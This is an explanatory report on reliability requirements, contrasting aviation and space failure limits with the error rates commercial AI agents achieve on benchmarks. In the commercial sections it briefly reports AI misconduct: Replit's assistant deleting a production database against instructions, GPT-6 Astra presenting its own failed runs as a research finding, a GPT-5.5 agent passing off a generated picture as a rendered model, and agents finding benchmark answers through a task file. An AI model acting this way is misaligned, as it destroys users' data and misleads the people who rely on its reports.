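# Reliability requirements for AI in safety-critical space missions and in commercial applications

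## What is a reliability requirement, and how does an AI system's error rate relate to it?

A reliability requirement is a limit on how often a system may fail, or on the chance that it fails at all, over a stated time and under stated conditions. Engineers set such limits for aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear power stations and telephone exchanges, and the limits differ by many powers of ten because some failures have far worse consequences than others. A shop may lose a sale if its website recommends the wrong product, but a lunar lander may crash where nobody can repair it if its software computes the wrong altitude. An artificial intelligence (AI) component that is wrong once in a thousand times can therefore be a good commercial product and still be unfit to land a spacecraft by itself.

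*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, relates the harm a failure does to how often it can be tolerated. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. Designers grade a system's failures by severity and usually set a maximum acceptable probability for each grade.

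A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or destroy the vehicle. NASA's *Appendix A. Definitions*, the glossary to the agency's software engineering rules, also includes mission failure, so software on an uncrewed probe can qualify. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), software is also safety-critical if it detects or limits a hazard that something else creates.

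### Three ways to state a requirement

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that the right form for a reliability requirement depends on the system's job. For a system that continuously controls something dangerous, such as an aircraft in flight, engineers set a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation. For a system that mostly waits, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, they set a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails each time it has to act. If a mission has a natural length, they can set the probability of completing it without a failure. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, which writes common standards for European space projects, defines reliability as a probability over a specified period.

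If the failure rate stays constant, the chance P of at least one failure during a period is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

and the chance of completing the period is the remainder, exp(−rate × time). Suppose a spacecraft computer fails on average once in 100,000 hours and has to work for a year, or 8,760 hours. Rate × time is 0.0876, so P is 8.4% and the computer has a 91.6% chance of lasting the year. When rate × time is far below one, P almost equals it, and engineers often just multiply. The reverse conversion is rate = −ln(1 − P) / time. A planner who accepts a 1% chance of failure over ten years needs a failure rate of about 1.15 in ten million hours.

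| Failure rate | Chance of failure in a 10-hour flight | In a 1-year mission | In a 10-year mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 1% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.01% | 8.4% | 58% |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 0.0001% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1 in a billion hours | 0.000001% | 0.0009% | 0.009% |

A computer that is reliable enough for an aircraft flight can be far too unreliable for a long space mission. Siewiorek and Narasimhan, in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, point out that an aircraft's computer has to survive only until landing, when mechanics could replace it, while a spacecraft's computer has to last the whole mission without physical repair. Large fleets also accumulate many operating hours. The figure that civil aviation usually quotes for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. At that rate, Littlewood and Strigini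 give a chance of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years. That probability corresponds to 100 million flying hours across the fleet, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft.

A system's failure rate is its probability of failure on demand multiplied by the frequency of demands. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) mentions nuclear protection systems that may fail once in 10,000 demands. With one demand a year, such a system fails when needed about once in 10,000 years, or 88 million hours.

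These calculations assume a constant rate, but the rate often varies in real missions. Failures of flight-control electronics that affect safety are most likely at take-off and landing, so the 1993 paper suggests a limit per flight instead of per hour. An hourly average would be even more misleading for a probe that coasts for years and then lands within minutes.

### Reliability, availability and safety

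Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, availability as readiness for correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A web service that crashes 100 times a day but restarts within a second each time is unreliable, yet it is available about 99.9% of the time. Its users may hardly notice the crashes, but the same failures in a computer steering a descent could cause the loss of the spacecraft.

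Spacecraft designers often give up availability to gain safety. According to Siewiorek and Narasimhan, most spacecraft respond to a detected error by entering a "safe" mode, in which they shed nonessential electrical loads, stop their normal work, turn their solar panels for maximum power and wait for commands. The spacecraft survives, but the mission produces nothing while engineers on the ground look for a remedy, which may take days or weeks.

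Availability is the natural measure when losses grow with the length of an outage, as in an airline reservation system. Needlessly strict requirements raise costs, and Avižienis and colleagues cite the Advanced Automation System, a planned American air traffic control system, as an example. Its original limit was three seconds of complete outage a year, which a new contract relaxed to five minutes in 1994.

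### From an AI component's errors to a system's failures

An AI component's error rate is the share of its outputs that are wrong, while a failure rate is the number of failures per hour. Comparing the two requires knowing how many outputs the component produces per hour. A component that is 99.9% accurate and makes one decision a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, of which about 3.6 are wrong. If those errors were independent and each one destroyed the vehicle, the chance of surviving an hour would be exp(−3.6), or less than 3%.

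Most errors do not cause a system failure. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as a departure from correct service. (NASA's glossary reverses the first two, defining a fault as the manifestation of an error.) A wrong output from an AI component is a failure of that component but only an internal error of the spacecraft. Whether it causes the spacecraft to fail depends partly on redundancy, deliberate or accidental, and partly on what the system does next. The software may never use the wrong value, or a new value may overwrite it in time. If a camera-based position estimate is wrong for one second, for example, a comparison with the gyroscopes may expose the error before any thruster fires.

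The relation can be written as a product:

system failure rate = outputs per hour × error rate × share of errors that reach the vehicle uncorrected and cause it to fail

If a component makes 3.6 errors an hour, a required failure rate of one in a million hours allows only one in 3.6 million errors to be harmful. A rate of one in a billion hours allows one in 3.6 billion. With a tenth as many errors, at 99.99% accuracy, the stricter requirement would allow one in 360 million, so the rest of the system would still have to provide most of the protection.

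The product can be misleading because errors cluster. Glare on a lens can spoil sixty estimates in a row, and a filter that rejects one odd value may accept sixty that are consistent with each other. Engineers therefore need to know how the system handles the errors the component actually makes, which isolated, random errors represent poorly.

The time available to correct an error also matters. Siewiorek and Narasimhan compare commercial systems, which are often down for an hour or more while staff repair them, with aircraft systems that must deal with a problem in milliseconds. A spacecraft in cruise can usually wait days for help from the ground, but during a planetary encounter it cannot. An error rate that is harmless in one phase of a mission may therefore be dangerous in the next.

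### Random hardware failures and design faults

Hardware wears out, breaks or suffers damage from radiation. These failures affect individual parts at random, so redundancy works well against them. If each of two computers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a mission, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million.

Software has no parts to wear out. Littlewood and Strigini call it "pure design" in their 2000 paper, meaning that its failures always come from design faults, which people introduce by mistake. Every copy has the same design faults, and each fault causes failures only on certain inputs. Those inputs can make all the copies fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the one-in-a-million figure then no longer holds.

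The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed in this way, according to the inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996). The rocket had two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and movement, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large, so the active unit shut down its processor. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, because that unit had stopped for the same reason during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

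Both units were in working order. The specification required a shutdown after any such exception, and Lions traces that rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. Shutting down and handing over to a backup is sensible when a part breaks, but here the backup had the same fault.

### Why software can have a failure probability

Papadopoulos (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, suggests that a program can have a measurable reliability even though it always gives the same output for the same inputs. Some engineers object that such a program is simply right or wrong, so it has no reliability to measure. Papadopoulos compares the program to a die: someone who knew everything about the die and its surroundings could work out how it will land, but people still give the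 throw a probability because they lack that knowledge.

With software, nobody can say exactly which inputs will arrive, or which untried inputs would trigger a fault. Littlewood and Strigini remark that if the developers knew which inputs would trigger a fault, they could fix it.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, relate a program's chance of failure to its error rate per input. Let p be the chance that a single input produces a failure, and let the program handle K inputs an hour for t hours. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which for small p is approximately 1 − exp(−Ktp). This is the earlier formula with K × p as the failure rate. Suppose a flight control program handles ten inputs a second and may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Then p must be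 no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, or fewer than three failures in a quadrillion inputs.

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* describes how IEC 61508, the international functional safety standard, treats software execution as a series of random trials. The paper reports success with this idea in assessing protection software for British nuclear power plants.

A failure probability estimated this way applies only to a program in a particular environment. The software in Ariane 5's inertial units was taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 built up much more horizontal velocity early in its flight, and on the first launch this produced an input that made the software fail. A failure probability estimated from Ariane 4 flights would therefore not have applied to Ariane 5.

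### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that the system, as specified and built, does what its users need in real conditions. In NASA's words, verification ensures that "you built it right" and validation ensures that "you built the right thing".

Ariane 5 shows how a system can meet its specification and still fail. The supplier of the inertial units followed the specification, including the instruction to stop the processor. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, so checking the units against it did not require testing that trajectory. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report* (1996) quotes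 the board as blaming "specification and design errors" in the software.

### Where a learned component fits in

A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. ECSS describes a machine learning model as a function that maps inputs to outputs, with parameters determined by training. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters. Developers can then freeze the model so that its parameters no longer change.

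A neural network usually gives the same output for the same input, because its arithmetic is fixed once its training ends. Exceptions include chatbots that choose at random among likely words and models that keep learning in operation. Otherwise, a network's errors resemble design faults. Two computers running identical copies will misjudge the same image in the same way, so a second copy offers no protection against the mistake.

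The main difficulty is predicting how the network will handle inputs that its developers never tried. A network may overfit, matching its training data so closely that it makes errors on new data. Its measured error rate estimates how often it errs on inputs like those in the test, and this estimate may not hold for a different camera, planet or angle of sunlight.

Machine learning and safety engineering also use some terms differently. In machine learning, "validation data" are examples that developers use to tune settings such as the number of layers in a network, so a network can pass through that step without any validation in the engineering sense. The usual measures of quality differ as well. Machine learning developers often use the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases that it finds. The score doesn't account for hours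 of operation or harm. As a rule of thumb, ECSS regards a score above 0.9 as very good, though it adds that the acceptable level depends on how critical the application is. A model that misses nearly one case in ten can reach that score. The ECSS handbook also warns that machine learning and safety analysis both rely on probabilities but often define the key concepts differently.

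## Which error rates do commercial AI deployments accept, and why?

A business can afford an AI component's errors if the component's correct outputs earn more than the errors cost. The acceptable error rate depends on how much each mistake costs and how many mistakes someone catches in time. For example, a bank that lets software approve loans can accept few mistakes, because one bad loan can wipe out the profit from many good ones.

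### The break-even error rate

Let p be the component's error rate. Suppose that a correct output is worth b, an error that nobody catches costs L, and checking one output costs c. The check catches a share d of the errors. The business discards those outputs, which then earn nothing and do no harm. The average gain per output is

(1 − p)b − p(1 − d)L − c

The first term is the value of the correct outputs, the second is the expected loss from errors that get past the check, and the third is the cost of checking. The gain is positive when

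p < (b − c) / (b + (1 − d)L)

Without a check, c and d are zero. If b is 1 and L is 20, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%, because each error cancels the profit from twenty correct outputs. If L is one billion, the limit is about one in a billion. Civil aviation uses the same number for catastrophic failures, but per flight hour rather than per output.

Adding a check that costs 0.1 and catches 90% of errors raises the limit from 4.8% to 30% when L is 20, so a component that is wrong more than a quarter of the time becomes worth using. When L is one billion, the same check raises the limit only to about nine in a billion, because a tenth of the errors still get through and each costs a billion. To tolerate a 1% error rate at that L, the business would need a check that also costs 0.1 but misses no more than about one error in 11 million.

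Checking can also cost more than it saves. A check prevents an average loss of pdL per output, so it saves money only if p is above c/(dL), which is about 0.56% in the example with L at 20. If a component's error rate is below that, the business does better to skip the check and accept the losses.

The formula compares using the component with doing nothing. If a person could do the same job at a net gain of v, the component has to beat v, and the numerator becomes b − c − v. With v at 0.5, L at 20 and no check, the limit drops from 4.8% to 2.4%. The formula also assumes that the check never rejects a correct output, though real reviewers sometimes do.

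### How reliable are commercial AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Developers usually report only the share of test tasks an agent completes. That gives a rough value for p, but a business also needs to know whether the agent would succeed if it repeated the same task, and how much damage its failures do.

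In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured these things for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

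Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also rephrased the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the data format, and asked the agents after each task how confident they were. Another AI model looked for broken rules and rated how serious the errors were. The team used these runs to calculate twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, lists the scores, and the table below gives the range across the 15 agents for the most important measures.

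| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of tasks completed) | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability score | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Match between average confidence and success | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are rephrased | 0.76 | 0.96 |
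| Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

The score for repeated runs is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and an even split would score 0. An agent would reach 0.87, the best score in the table, if all five runs had the same outcome on 80% of the tasks and one run differed from the other four on each remaining task.

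Businesses can avoid predictable failures more easily than random ones. If an agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks, staff can learn which ones they are and do them by hand, but if it fails on a random tenth, they have to check every output.

A business could also let the agent work alone when it is confident and send the other cases to staff. This works only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The fifth measure in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent, which completed 80.0% of tasks, scored only 0.54.

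Rabanser and colleagues conclude that about two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability, with almost no gain in reliability on the GAIA benchmark. Two agents with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7% had the same overall reliability score of 0.76. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

The team kept safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a good average. They calculated safety risk by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, much as the break-even formula multiplies p by L. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench.

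These scores are not reliabilities in the engineering sense, and nobody can convert them into failures per hour. The paper points out that the engineering definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, none of which an agent on the open web has.

The study's first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models. For the final version, the team added newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and corrected the consistency score, which had given every task a zero unless it had five identical outcomes. The team also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including through a file in the task's own directory. The main result held. According to Princeton, the new models were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The study predates Claude Fable 5.2 and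 GPT-6.2 Astra.

A very accurate agent might make these distinctions unimportant. In a companion post, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision. In the break-even formula without a check, those accuracies correspond to errors that cost about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as a correct output earns. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they doubt a straight-line projection of their data, which would reach perfect reliability in three years. Going from 99.999% accuracy to one error in a billion would take four more tenfold reductions, each about as hard as the last if error rates behave the same way.

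### Why a low success rate can still be useful

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in 23 categories of work including architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average cost was $632.60. Agents received the client's brief and files. Trained evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

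When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic released its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model scored 41.3% at high effort, and three other models scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

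An agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects has an error rate of 58.7%, which would be unacceptable in almost any system that acts on its outputs directly. But a freelance client can check the work before using it. If it is bad, the client loses some money and time and can still hire a professional.

The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of what the client can afford to spend. If the client's inspection catches every bad result, d is 1 and the limit on p becomes (b − c)/b, where c covers both the agent's attempt and the inspection. At a success rate of 41.3%, a project worth $632.60 justifies spending up to $261 in total, and a project worth $200 justifies up to $83. At 2.5%, the limits were $16 and $5, which would hardly pay for a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. These limits assume that the agent succeeds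 equally often on cheap and expensive projects.

They also assume that inspection is perfect. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it on older models. On work by GPT-5.5, the judge accepted 17.9% of projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted all the good work, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the bad work. Because most of the work was bad, at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were failures.

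One of the GPT-5.5 projects shows why the judge had trouble. The task was to redesign a bathroom and provide realistic pictures of the result. The agent produced a crude 3D model, then made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A client who glanced at the picture would have been satisfied, because the problem was visible only in the 3D file. A quick check may therefore catch few of the errors that matter.

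Review also lets a user benefit from repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.97%, so a user who can recognise the right answer will almost always get one. The chance that all five succeed is only 33%, which is the relevant figure when five customers make the same request and each receives the agent's first attempt. Real agents gain less from repetition because they fail on some tasks every time.

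Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for agents that assist a person. They say AI coding assistants are widely used, despite often being wrong, because people review their suggestions. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

Reviewing can take a lot of work, though. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models some of the regular work of their research organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit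 on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. A reviewer has to examine how the experiment ran, as well as its conclusions, to notice the mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up on six models including Fable 5.2, found that none met the employee standard. Epoch does partly automate making basic charts, because Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. A basic chart is also quick to check against its data.

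### How errors compound over many steps

An agent that takes many steps can fail at any of them. If each step succeeds with probability q, the steps are independent and nobody corrects errors, the chance of completing n steps is qⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 100 of them. *Agent reliability*, from Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, gives a shorter example in which eight steps at 95% each all succeed about 66% of the time.

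| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 100 steps with a probability of 99%, an agent needs an error rate of at most about one in 10,000 per step. An agent can therefore perform much better when tested on short tasks than it will on long ones.

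Errors can also change the goal of later steps. Arize describes a voice agent at Uber that books rides. A mother asked for a ride to San Francisco airport while her child said they wanted pizza, and the agent began to change the route towards a restaurant. Uber's tests before release missed the problem. The company noticed it in real use, when conversations that usually took four or five turns became longer.

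If an agent that is 99% accurate per step notices and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. The Center for AI Safety used this kind of correction in its tests. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. This improved the results.

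The calculation predicts that long jobs should fail more often than short ones, but the Center for AI Safety did not find this on the Remote Labor Index. Success rates stayed level or rose slightly on jobs that had taken a professional longer, probably because human hours are a poor guide to difficulty for an AI model. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The compounding formula is therefore most useful when the steps are similar and errors persist.

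### Uptime and correctness

Companies that sell access to AI models often promise their business customers a minimum uptime, the share of time in which the service responds. An uptime of 99.9% allows 8.8 hours of outage a year, and 99.99% allows 53 minutes, but neither figure limits how many answers may be wrong. If a service is up 99.9% of the time and 80% of its answers are correct, 79.9% of requests get a correct answer. Raising the uptime to 99.99% increases that share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

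Outages and wrong answers also have different causes. Rabanser and colleagues left availability out of their measures because it depends on the servers that run a model, not on how the agent behaves. In 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and later restored it. Customers could not use the models during the suspension, so it reduced availability without producing any wrong answers.

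An outage is usually easier to deal with than a wrong answer because the customer's software can detect that no reply has arrived, then try again, switch to another provider or pass the request to a person. In the break-even formula, this means the customer catches nearly every outage at almost no cost. A wrong answer arrives on time and in the right format, so someone has to check its content to find the error.

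### Losses that an average hides

The break-even formula uses a single average cost for an error, although the errors of one agent can differ enormously in cost. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case at Replit, whose AI assistant writes and runs software for its users. The assistant deleted a production database (a business's live database) despite instructions not to. It also makes harmless mistakes, and counting errors would give each of these the same weight as the deletion.

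Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 errors each cost about as much as a correct output earns, and the other one deletes a database worth 100,000 times as much. The average error then costs about 101 times what a correct output earns, and the limit on the error rate without a check is about 1%. If a backup reduces the cost of the deletion to 200 times what a correct output earns, the average falls to 1.2 times and the limit rises to 45%, even though the agent makes the same errors. Without a backup, the deletion is irreversible, and later profits may not be enough to replace what was lost. The average cost can also be hard to estimate in advance, because an error that accounts for only one in 1,000 errors may never appear in a test.

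The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. If an error costs 20 in total but the business pays only 2, the business profits at error rates of up to 33%, while the limit is 4.8% when everyone's losses are counted. Courts can shift some of the cost back to the business. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. Money is a poorer remedy when an error kills a bystander who did not choose the risk, as an error by a driverless car can.

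Finally, the average gain is a poor guide for an operator that could not survive the worst case. Suppose a correct output is worth 1, an error costs one billion, and the error rate is one in two billion. The average gain per output is then 0.5, so by the formula, the component is worth using. Over a billion outputs, however, there is a 39% chance of at least one error. A company with reserves of 100 million would probably go bankrupt at the first error and never earn the later profits that the average includes. It may reasonably demand a much lower error rate than the formula gives, or refuse the risk whatever the expected profit. A space agency with a single lander is in a similar position, because it has no other landings to make up for the loss.

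## Which failure rates do aviation and space authorities require?

Civil aviation has a single scale that links the severity of a failure to how often it is allowed to happen. Space agencies and regulators use several kinds of limit, depending on whether a failure would kill a crew, endanger people on the ground, end a science mission or disable one of a company's many satellites. Some of their rules contain no failure rate.

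### The severity scale in civil aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grades "failure conditions" in large passenger aircraft. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard, such as the loss of all altitude displays, regardless of which failures or mistakes caused it. The FAA's current guidance to manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives a maximum average probability per flight hour for each grade.

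| Severity | Typical effect | FAA's term for the limit | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | Extremely remote | about 1 in 10 million |
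| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 1 in a billion |

The limit on a failure's probability becomes a hundred times stricter with each step up in severity. Failures that only inconvenience passengers have no limit, and manufacturers need not calculate a probability for minor failures.

Each figure is an average over all the hours that all aircraft of a type will fly. A limit of one in a billion per hour therefore allows a failure probability of five in a billion over a five-hour flight, and all of that risk may come during the landing.

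The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines. It may accept a calculated result of three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, but a design that meets the number may still not satisfy the regulation. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Failures with a common cause count as a single failure, so manufacturers get no credit for a backup computer against a software fault that would stop both computers, as one did on Ariane 5.

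### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure began with accident statistics. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from a group of European regulators called the Joint Aviation Authorities, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Problems with aircraft systems caused about 10% of those accidents, or one per ten million hours, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely, and divided the total equally:

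1 accident per million hours × 10% ÷ 100 conditions = 1 per billion hours

Dividing the total let engineers judge each system separately. Otherwise, they could not have known whether an aircraft met the target until they had analysed all its systems together.

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in an aviation magazine, gives a different starting point, about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. With the same 10% share, systems caused four accidents per ten million hours, and the target of one per ten million was meant as an improvement. Both accounts give the same total for all systems and the same 100 conditions. The FAA first attached numbers to its probability terms in 1982.

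The JAA guidance describes the figure of 100 conditions as arbitrary. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, all at the limit, its systems would cause three catastrophic accidents per ten million flying hours, three times the target. With 100 conditions at the limit, the fleet in the earlier example would have about ten catastrophic accidents in its 100 million flying hours. One in a billion is therefore each condition's share of the permitted risk, and a whole aircraft can have a much higher accident rate.

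This scheme has no numerical failure limit for software itself. According to the JAA guidance, it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain after development and testing. Manufacturers instead follow a development process that is stricter when a failure would be more severe. A flight control program may therefore contribute to a failure condition whose probability must not exceed one in a billion, even though nobody has calculated how often the program itself will fail.

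### The levels of IEC 61508

Other industries use IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, or standards derived from it. It covers electronic safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and defines four safety integrity levels. Each level sets a range of dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or often, and a range of probabilities of failure on demand for functions needed no more than about once a year.

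| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Aviation's limit for a hazardous condition equals the upper limit of level 3, and its limit for a catastrophic condition is at the strictest end of level 4. The nuclear protection systems mentioned earlier, which may fail once in 10,000 demands, are on the boundary between levels 3 and 4.

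*Benefits of using functional safety in commercial space applications* (Lumpe and Seidl, 2025) explains that the space industry does not use these levels. Space standards deal with reliability, availability, maintainability and safety together. Functional safety requires only that a system reach a safe state after a fault, but spacecraft designers also want the system to recover. A lander halfway through its descent has no safe way to stop, unlike a chemical plant, which can usually shut down and stay shut down.

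Lumpe and Seidl add that IEC 61508 generally handles design faults through managed processes rather than statistics. The standard also contains the statistical treatment of software described earlier, but in most projects a level 4 label on a program reflects how carefully its developers worked, not a measured failure rate of one in 100 million hours.

### NASA's loss-of-crew limits

For crewed flights, NASA limits the chance per mission of "loss of crew", which means the death or permanent disability of at least one crew member. The limit was 1 in 270 in the contracts for the commercial crew programme, under which Boeing and SpaceX developed capsules to take astronauts to the International Space Station. *NASA Commercial Crew Program*, a 2018 report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, confirms this figure but finds that NASA officials differed in the limits and assumptions they planned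 to apply.

| Who would assess the risk | Limit | Model of orbital debris | Credit for safety measures in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency-level certification | 1 in 150 | updated | yes |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | updated | no |
| Programme office | 1 in 270 | older | no |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | updated for SpaceX, older for Boeing | no |

The assumptions matter because debris hitting the capsule in orbit has the largest effect on the result. The updated model includes a wider range of debris sizes and makes any limit harder to meet. Measures in orbit, such as inspecting the capsule for damage with the station's cameras, make the limit easier to meet. GAO pointed out that the same capsule could meet 1 in 270 under one set of assumptions and miss 1 in 150 under another.

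NASA also limits the risk in particular phases. In an interview published by Boing Boing (2011), programme manager Ed Mango gave limits of 1 in 500 each for ascent and entry, so that a company could not offset a riskier return with a very safe ascent. Together, these limits allow a risk of about 1 in 250, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 270 for the whole mission, so a capsule had to do better than at least one of them. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) sets a stricter limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined. Its limit for the whole mission is 1 in 200, which leaves about 1 in 330 for the time in orbit. The limit for losing the mission, with or without harm to the crew, is 1 in 55.

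According to GAO, NASA documented that Boeing met its contract's loss-of-crew requirement in August 2019 and SpaceX in March 2020. Yet NASA classed Boeing's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, as a serious mishap. NASA took 21 months to do so, NASA OIG (the agency's inspector general) found, and decided to fly the next mission of Boeing's Starliner capsule without a crew. The astronauts survived, and one mishap cannot refute a loss-of-crew probability of 1 in 270. But the calculation covers only the failure scenarios that analysts thought of and modelled. NASA's independent safety panel warned in 2018 against treating the result as an absolute measure of the risk in flight. The programme manager called it most useful as a design tool, and both companies added debris shielding to improve their figures.

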